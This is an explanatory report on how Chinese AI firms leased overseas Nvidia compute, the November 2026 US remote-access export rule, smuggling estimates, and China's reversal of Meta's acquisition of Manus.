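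Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became the main location. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites there hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that researchers have tracked to data centres with Chinese-linked tenants. Two of the sites belong to DayOne, which began as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data-centre operator. GDS still owns a quarter of DayOne. DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk takes the company to be ByteDance.

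Some of this business would probably have come to the region without export controls. Doug Adams, who runs NTT Global Data Centers, told Asia Times that most customers in the area would rather be in Singapore or its neighbours than in Hong Kong. American companies had rerouted undersea cables away from Hong Kong after Washington raised security concerns. Alibaba and ByteDance also use South-East Asian data centres to serve cloud customers outside China. This is ordinary foreign expansion, though it may use the same kinds of chips as training.

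Chinese companies also looked outside South-East Asia for computing power. In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips.

### Leases in 2026

Chinese policy, as well as American export controls, gave companies a reason to train abroad. The Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China, but the Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Asia Times reported that many of them therefore sought Nvidia chips overseas.

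The leases grew much larger. Tencent arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle, an American cloud company, in South-East Asian data centres, and ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar long-term leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times. Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern.

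Moonshot, the laboratory that makes the Kimi models, was discussing clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models to users rather than to train them. The talks followed a White House statement that Moonshot had gained access to Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand.

By then Nvidia was reportedly limiting such rentals itself. Its sales staff told cloud companies verbally that at least 51 per cent of their services had to go to non-Chinese customers. The quota did not apply to existing leases, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. If other providers had the same trouble, the quota could leave chips idle or uninstalled. BIS then issued a rule, in force from 19 November 2026, requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data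 centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

### Leased chips and smuggled chips

Leasing chips in Malaysia or Indonesia moves the work out of China, but the chips' owner can end the arrangement. Smuggling chips into China breaches US export controls and leaves the work there, though the buyer can keep the chips.

Smugglers use some of the same countries. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments were worth about $13.4 million, but trade statistics point to a much larger total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B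 of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the gap as a sign of smuggling, though the figures cannot prove what was in the servers.

Stricter enforcement against smuggling encouraged leasing. People in the industry told the Journal in 2025 that smuggling had become harder. It was also expensive, and by late 2026 a rack of Blackwell chips that sold for about $600,000 internationally reportedly cost $2.8 million in China.

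Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, shows how hard it can be to tell illegal chip exports from remote use. It was reportedly South-East Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. Business Standard reports questions about whether its chips reached China illegally or Chinese companies used them remotely. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation.

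### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2026 that remote access would provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of that year and about a third by the end of 2027. It calculated the total by adding Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power rented from foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report, gives the underlying quantities but no margin of error.

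In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It estimated that more than a third of the total came from remote access. In November, ChinaTalk used a new model and lowered its estimate of that share to about a fifth.

| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100 equivalents) | China's total (H100 equivalents) | Rented share |
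|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | over 0.9 million* | 2.8 million | over a third |
| IFP, for 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22%* |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | about 6 million* | about a fifth |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32%* |

\* Calculated from the other two figures in the row.

The estimates for 2026 are fairly close on how much computing power Chinese companies rented, but vary more on how much China had altogether. The rented share depends on both figures.

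Smuggled chips are one reason the total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. IFP attributes about a fifth of China's supply to smuggling, or roughly 900,000. IFP's rented share for 2026 would be about 25 per cent using Epoch AI's lowest estimate and 19 per cent using its highest. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI's figures stop a year earlier.

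The estimate for 2027 is less certain because it projects that rented computing power will almost triple in a year. IFP made it before BIS issued the November rule, while urging the government to restrict remote access. ChinaTalk, which described its numbers as "illustrative, not gospel", also favoured restrictions, so neither group had an obvious reason to understate the problem.

A simple share may also understate how useful the rented chips are to Chinese laboratories for training advanced models, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk put the rented share at about a third when counting only computing power that could train the most advanced models.

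### What moved and what stayed in China

Chinese companies moved training runs and data to South-East Asia and brought the finished models back. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of both GDS and DayOne, told Asia Times that although Chinese companies could not import the restricted chips, "you can export your data to train your model" and then import the result. His companies profit from the arrangement, but he was right that US rules restricted chip shipments but not the movement of data or Chinese models.

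Chinese rules bar the large technology companies from taking private data out of the country, according to industry insiders who spoke to the Financial Times. If a Chinese client wants a model customised with its own records, that training has to happen in China. Companies were also increasingly using Chinese chips to answer users' requests, since this depends less on Nvidia's best hardware than training does.

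Most of the people also stayed in China. In the Malaysian case, the company did the preparation in China and sent four engineers for a limited time. Its new entity in Kuala Lumpur had Malaysian directors, but it existed so that the Chinese developer could rent servers. Alibaba and ByteDance remained Chinese companies headquartered in China.

Because the companies kept so much at home, they could change locations more easily. The unnamed company replaced a Singaporean tenant with a Malaysian one without changing data centres. But it still depended on a landlord who depended on Nvidia. RSA's programmers in Brisbane used ordinary computers and had no such dependence. When Oracle cancelled the lease, Tencent could keep its engineers, data and finished models, but it had to find another 100,000 chips.

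## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

US export law still covered the chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia, even when a foreign firm owned the data centre and nobody had shipped anything to China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its authority over those chips to restrict who could use them remotely. That authority came from a provision with no real counterpart in the encryption rules of the 1990s.

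### Why US law covers a chip in Malaysia

The provision is the foreign direct product rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It applies US export law to foreign-made products that are the direct product of certain American technology or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this can include goods that have no American parts and never pass through the United States, because their makers used American design software or American-designed equipment. Nvidia has its most advanced chips made mainly in Taiwan, so an ordinary export rule would miss many shipments of them.

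Foreign programmers could avoid US control by writing their own encryption without American help, but a factory in Taiwan cannot make an advanced AI chip outside US control, because it depends on American tools. The chip stays under US law even when a foreign company builds it into a foreign server, according to an article in National Law Review (2026).

Even where the US controlled a chip, it did not necessarily control who could use it over a network. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the supplier sent the user no goods, software or technology. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At the time, few people would have seen renting computing power as a substitute for buying an embargoed computer.

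By October 2023, BIS had written that China might use rented computing to undermine the chip controls and that the agency was still considering how to respond, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025).

### The Diffusion Rule and the House bill

The first response was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, which appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 close allies and a quota for most others. Large data-centre operators could apply for general approval if they accepted security conditions and limits on where they put their computing power. A buyer could also receive chips worth up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. (TPP, total processing performance, is the measure of computing power in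 US export rules.)

The Diffusion Rule dealt with remote access indirectly. It put a new export control on the weights of some advanced AI models and created a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unlicensed export of those weights. A cloud company that let a Chinese customer train such a model could therefore break the law even though it had only rented out machines. The government never tested this approach. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

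BIS issued a policy statement instead. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) says that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms became a "red flag", a sign that the chips might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The cloud company itself risked being added to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The statement gave suppliers a reason to ask questions but did not require a licence for ordinary commercial training.

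Congress took a more direct route with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote use of controlled technology so that BIS could regulate cloud services as it regulates shipments. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the new version by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The same month, BIS made some chips easier to sell to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The Senate had still not passed the bill when BIS acted in November.

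### From a statute to a regulation

The rule followed a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre company under criminal investigation. Huang lost his job for 11 days. BIS announced the rule on 15 November. It took effect on the 19th as an interim final rule, which meant that it applied while the public could still comment, until January.

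The announcement, BIS (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue it. BIS also writes "super intelligence", or SI, where nearly everyone else writes artificial intelligence, but the rule covers chips that companies were already renting, not just more powerful future technology.

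The rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. BIS kept one part it needed, which extends the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination.

### Section 744.24

The rule's main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the person doing so knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries that include China. BIS decides applications case by case, and none of the EAR's usual licence exceptions apply.

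On paper, BIS still controls the movement of hardware, but whether that movement is legal now depends on who will use the hardware afterward.

The ultimate-parent test addresses arrangements like the one used successfully by the company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia, where it rented servers through a local entity. Under section 744.24, the nationality of that entity's directors makes no difference if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The encryption rules had no such test, so RSA could work through a subsidiary in Brisbane.

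Using an intermediary does little to avoid the rule either, because the section covers access provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS would treat a non-Chinese tenant as covered if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a chip seller must get information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly under Chinese ownership or control. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sums this up as having to know the customer's customer. A seller in California or Taiwan has to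 rely on records kept in Johor, but it has a strong reason to demand them, and a data centre that wants more chips has a strong reason to supply them.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, whether the links are physical or digital. An operator therefore cannot put 500 H100s for a Chinese customer in each of two connected buildings and count each building separately. The threshold is harder to apply across unconnected operators. A company could rent a few hundred chips from each of several operators that know nothing of each other. A single training run across all of those chips would arguably link the sites, but the individual operators might not be able to see it.

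BIS also covered changes in use after delivery. If a data centre imports chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to Alibaba, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence once the threshold is passed. The data-centre operator is responsible even if it had no part in the original import, and suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this. American encryption code also stayed under US control abroad, but officials had little hope of finding every copy. Control should be easier to enforce for chips, because a rack stays in one place and its owner will probably want to buy more, which gives it a reason to comply.

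The rule exempts one use. A data centre can provide computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it may not generate new content. The exemption is useful for TikTok's video feed or Alibaba's online shops, but it does not let either company also use the same chips to train a language model.

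### How much is 12 million TPP?

National Law Review converts the threshold into a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent out up to 757 of them, or about 95 standard servers, to covered companies without crossing the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

The leases reported before the rule were all much larger. The table assumes that the chips in the Malaysian case were H100s and that the Blackwell chips were B200s.

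| Lease or proposed lease | Chips | TPP | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | about 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Moonshot, Europe (under discussion) | 8,000 | 288 million | 24 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |

What could someone train with the 758 H100s? Each can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days that gives:

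758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold cluster would need more than 50 years to perform that many. More recent flagship models may well have required more operations.

DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model that became the basis of DeepSeek's well-known R1, needed a smaller training run. It has 37 billion weights active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual approximation of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same 758 chips could do in a little over four months. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a developer from training a frontier model in one data centre, but it still allows adapting existing models and even training a respectable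 one slowly.

The limit is also low compared with earlier policy. The Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for a single buyer was more than twice as large. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old rule limited a year's purchases and the new one limits the capacity that Chinese tenants can use at any time, regardless of when the data centre bought it.

### Licences for five countries

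The rule also now requires a licence for advanced chips to enter or change hands in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the tenant is. BIS sees a high risk that chips in these countries will be diverted to prohibited users. Even a Malaysian bank that wants chips for its own use needs a licence. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of what it shipped and to whom.

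BIS can add other countries, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says BIS will look for governments that tolerate evasion. The penalties BIS has mentioned include import restrictions. This is a harsher version of what the United States tried with the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1998, when it persuaded other governments to adopt their own controls. Malaysia does not have to pass a law this time, since US law already covers the chips it wants to import.

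The exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage. A data centre in Johor with an American parent can now face less strict rules than its neighbour for the same server. But the exemption covers only the country licence, so an American owner that rents to ByteDance above the threshold still needs a licence under section 744.24.

### Existing leases

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. BIS guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026).

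This is legally the weakest part of the rule. A new shipment is an export or re-export, and a new use can at least be called a transfer, but a data centre that has rented the same chips to the same tenant since 2024 is not shipping them or changing how they are used. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition from which the 90-day licence would exempt operators. It also does not define "significant", though BIS presumably means the 12 million threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators without a licence would "face future export restrictions".

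That warning may deter operators even if the legal theory fails, because few that hope to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will want to spend two years in a dispute with BIS over the previous one.

Section 744.23 already required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. In the new rule's preamble, BIS says that this requirement always applied when a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power, and that anyone who broke it should come forward. On this reading, many of the leases in Malaysia and Indonesia were unlawful from the start. It also means that 12 million TPP is not a safe limit, since a Chinese company that rents most of a small data centre could fall under section 744.23 with only 200 chips.

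The reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier statements. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power was outside the EAR. In October 2023 it said it was still evaluating a response to rented computing, which makes little sense if that month's rules had just banned the most obvious form of it. National Law Review mocks the claim, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good defence.

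WilmerHale also questions whether BIS had the power to regulate computing services. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and then issued the rule without the Act. Whether BIS had the power probably depends on the part of the rule. It could already attach conditions to its chip export licences, and a rule on new shipments is fairly close to that. Applying the same restriction to chips that left Taiwan years ago is harder to justify.

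### The first weeks

The early reports cover just over two weeks, and most rely on unnamed sources. They show landlords and lenders reacting faster than laboratories, as expected, since existing leases could continue until February.

According to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, bankers began to reassess a plan to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would use to serve ByteDance. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator from Dubai, cancelled a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier and gave up its deposit. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that Damac provided infrastructure for Alibaba. Damac did not comment, so the link to the rule is inferred from the timing.

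Some operators had prepared for this with contracts that let them end service to Chinese customers if US export controls changed, the Journal reported in an article that Mint reprinted. Aolani signed an American customer in September and wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027.

There is less evidence about the laboratories. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule, and one source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old and had a 90-day grace period, so it is unlikely to be the only reason for the delay. American companies had also been blocking what they called unauthorised distillation, the use of their models' answers to train rival models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution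 expects this blocking to affect Chinese developers sooner than the loss of computing power.

For Moonshot there is only a forecast, from a person familiar with its operations, who said the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that companies building products on existing models have noticed little effect (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). These companies rarely train models themselves, and those that do can manage with ordinary chips.

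### Huawei's chips as a substitute

DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to the Journal. It was working with Huawei long before November, so the rule did not cause this. But V5 will be an early test of whether other laboratories could do the same. Alibaba's chief executive has said that the next Qwen models are training on the company's own chips.

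The quantity of Chinese chips is as much an obstacle as their quality. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted, because US controls also restrict the equipment needed to make chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States. In mid-November DeepSeek limited use of its chatbot, reportedly to free computing power for training.

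A data centre in Malaysia also can't simply replace its Nvidia chips with Huawei's and keep its Chinese tenants. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes a May 2025 warning from BIS that anyone using certain Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking US rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. The warning matters little inside China, where BIS can't do much to enforce it, but it matters a good deal to a foreign operator that also buys from Nvidia. The November rule made the switch harder still by further restricting how Chinese chip designers can use factories abroad.

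Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba have the most to lose because they depend more on overseas Nvidia chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, and China to become less vulnerable to such controls later.

### For and against

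Supporters argue that if the United States will not sell ByteDance a chip because of what the company might do with it, letting the company use the same chip remotely defeats the purpose. Rented chips also supplied enough of China's AI computing power to matter. Chris Miller, the author of a history of the chip industry, told the Journal that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule a big shift. Supporters also hope that American companies, which have trouble building enough data centres at home, will take over the leases.

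Tan set out the opposing case six months before the rule. One argument is that the US government can watch a Chinese laboratory that uses an American cloud. This supports leaving American clouds open more than it supports leaving South-East Asian ones alone, if Chinese companies chose the region to avoid being watched.

The rule could also reduce sales of American chips. Southeast Asian data centres bought billions of dollars' worth of them, largely to serve Chinese tenants, and operators told the Journal that they might have to cut prices to attract anyone else. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, thinks that only American firms have enough demand to replace the Chinese tenants. Nvidia loses little if they do, but otherwise the cost falls first on Malaysia, which has gained more than its neighbours from the building boom.

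Supporters of the rule say that remote access to chips made Beijing care less about permission to buy them, so ending that access gives the United States more to bargain with. Tan reports the counter-argument that the government can use this leverage only once and should have saved it for a more dangerous moment. China also has leverage. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American industry needs for magnets, and both governments backed down. Beijing has condemned the November rule and promised "necessary steps", but no retaliation had been reported by early December.

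The deepest disagreement is over China's replacement of American chips with its own. Huang has argued that China should stay dependent on American chips. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, replies that Beijing has already decided to end that dependence and that American restraint would not change that. Beijing's policy before November supports Kuiken, since the authorities were asking companies to consider domestic chips even when H200s were available. But the companies still went to Malaysia for Nvidia chips. The rule removes that option, which should give Huawei more committed customers and more frustrated ones. Whether that trade-off is good for the United States depends on the value of a delay of a year or two, which nobody in the debate can measure.

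### Gaps

Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* thought officials had rushed the rule, and pointed to several drafting errors. The largest gap may come from the structure of export law. Section 744.24 covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip in Texas has not left the United States, so the rule does not require a licence for a Chinese company to rent it. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to cover American data centres as well.

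It is unclear how much this matters. The Straits Times' analysts doubt that large American cloud companies would take the risk, especially for a direct competitor, and the Tencent lease suggests that informal pressure from officials can be enough to deter them. But the Journal reports that Chinese companies are looking for computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties. In Europe they would have to evade section 744.24, while in the United States they would only have to hide their involvement from a cautious data center operator. Industry insiders say, however, that a cluster large enough to train a new model is hard to find in either place.

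Enforcement depends on export-control officers, and BIS had eight abroad in 2025, with only one in South-East Asia. It expects to have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. The officers mostly check that chips are where the owner says they are. In December 2025, one visited a warehouse and found servers that prosecutors say were dummies, carrying labels taken from real machines that had gone to China. Inspections reveal even less about remote use, because the servers are real and in the right building, and the officer has to work out from contracts and shell companies who is using them.

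Tighter control of leases could also increase smuggling. Some people in the industry expect small operators with only Chinese customers to find it more profitable to disappear and ship the chips to China.

### Tracking the chips

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would help with part of this by requiring ways to check where an exported chip is. One method researchers have proposed is to time a signal between the chip and servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If a chip that should be in Johor were in Shanghai, its replies to a server near Johor would take too long.

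The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026. SIA (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips. The association has an interest in opposing the bill, since it represents the companies that would have to build the mechanisms, but foreign customers may well dislike buying hardware that sends information to the US government.

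In early December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns chip sales, and the Match Act, which concerns chip-making equipment. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress has passed the package every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on this year's package.

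Location checks would mainly detect smuggling. If ByteDance rents a chip in Johor, the check would correctly show that the chip is in Johor, so BIS would still need the data centre's customer records to find out who was using it.

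## Moving researchers and companies

The Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia kept their headquarters and nearly all their staff at home. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports), moved both from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it that December. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the two companies to undo the sale, and they did.

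### What Manus moved

Manus had a company in Singapore well before it moved there. Its founder, Xiao Hong, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect in April 2022, and engineers there wrote the early version of the product. The Singaporean company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from about 2023. Manus came out in March 2025, and that spring the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture-capital firm Benchmark. It then moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, according to Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore shell, onshore roots*.

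The company also laid off staff in China, where it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026), a state-media report, says the company kept only core technical staff and stopped serving Chinese users. By December 2025 it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

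The technology evidently moved with the team, since the product carried on. But nobody has published a list of the code, data or patents that the Beijing company handed over, or the terms of the transfer. Ownership is also partly hidden. Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025, and press reports mention a holding company in the Cayman Islands that Chambers could not verify.

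Chinese start-ups commonly set up abroad to reach foreign investors and to face fewer restrictions on exports, data and investment, as Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). American rules may have mattered as much as Chinese ones in Manus's move. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies, and it looked into Benchmark's stake in Manus, according to *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), a column in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. If Manus moved mainly to keep its American investors, it was avoiding a foreign government's rules as well as its own government's.

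### The order to undo the sale

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the undisclosed price at between $2 billion and $3 billion. Meta had probably completed the acquisition, because Manus later had to delete some users' data from 29 December onward as part of the separation. Zhou, however, calls the acquisition "proposed".

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and acquisitions. On 27 April a different body, the National Development and Reform Commission office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, issued the decision. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered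 the parties to revoke the deal. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) notes that the government had never publicly used this power before.

The power comes from a set of measures in force since 2021. A foreign investor must apply for review before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, which can include key technologies and important internet services. An investor has control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even without a majority of the shares. The review has three stages that add up to 105 working days, and officials can extend the last. If they prohibit a deal that has already gone through, the parties must undo it. The parties can't appeal a review decision in court.

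The measures cover investment in China, whereas Meta had bought a company in Singapore. But they also cover indirect investment. Chambers thinks officials used this to treat Manus as a single project that began in China, whichever company owned it at the time. Zhou gives much the same explanation. Both are informed guesses by lawyers, because the published decision gives no reasons.

Zhou and Chambers differ on technology export controls, which Zhou lists first among the government's likely concerns. Chambers points out that the ministry named these controls only as something to assess and never announced a finding. The most relevant entry in China's catalogue of restricted technologies covers speech recognition and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages. Manus sold an agent to users overseas, so it is far from clear that the entry applied. The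 investment review is the only legal basis the government is known to have used.

### Enforcement from Beijing

Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), which had all invested before the sale, reportedly bought the company back for $2 billion, a price that Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) attributes to people in the market. Caixin also reports that Manus became independent again on 1 September under its three founders. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

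Beijing had several kinds of leverage to make an American company give up a Singaporean one. The founders were Chinese, and the Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave the country. Chambers stresses that this was guidance and not a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about it. Lianhe Zaobao treats the limits on Xiao and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, as real and says the authorities have since lifted them. Some restriction therefore probably existed, though its legal form is unclear.

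Some of the earlier investors were based in China too, and so was the original Butterfly Effect company. Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese businesses, which gave it a reason not to defy the order. Singapore did not resist. Its government said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a Caixin headline from July.

China stopped the sale of Manus to Meta but did not reverse the company's move to Singapore. In early December 2026 Manus still had an office and more than 100 staff there, and was also active in Japan and San Francisco. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, but no later report shows that it did. Manus has started to rebuild in China on a smaller scale. Global Times'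 *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026) says it was hiring for 11 positions to develop products for the Chinese market. Xiao has also registered a new, wholly owned company in Beijing with capital of 1,000 yuan, about $140 (UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* (2026)).

A home state's power over a company that has left therefore depends on what remains within its reach. Manus's founders went back to China, some of its shareholders were Chinese, and its buyer, Meta, had Chinese customers. A company whose founders had settled abroad with foreign passports, and whose investors were all American, would have been much harder to pull back. The order came only after Meta took control. Chinese officials do not seem to have objected publicly when Manus moved in mid-2025, so they may have cared more about who would own the company than about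 where it was. The American ultimate-parent test is based on a company's current owners, while Beijing also considered where the technology came from.

A founder who wants to copy Manus would have to deal with new Chinese rules earlier, before the company leaves. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe the first national regulation to bring together the rules on Chinese investment abroad. It has been in force since 1 July and, according to another Han Kun commentary, covers individuals as well as companies, controls resources that move across the border with an investment, and creates a security review for outbound deals. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that the securities regulator is also pushing companies to list their Chinese entity, rather than an offshore parent, in Hong Kong.

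### Chinese limits on travel

China has published one rule that bears directly on AI staff who want to travel. State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, lets the commerce ministry and other national departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country who has broken rules on export control, technology transfer or similar matters, if the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The text is in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

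Song and Guan's *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) points out that the order creates no general system of exit approval, and that officials may not stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer. The restrictions are therefore narrower than "sweeping", the word used in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. An older law already allowed exit bans on people whose departure might endanger national security.

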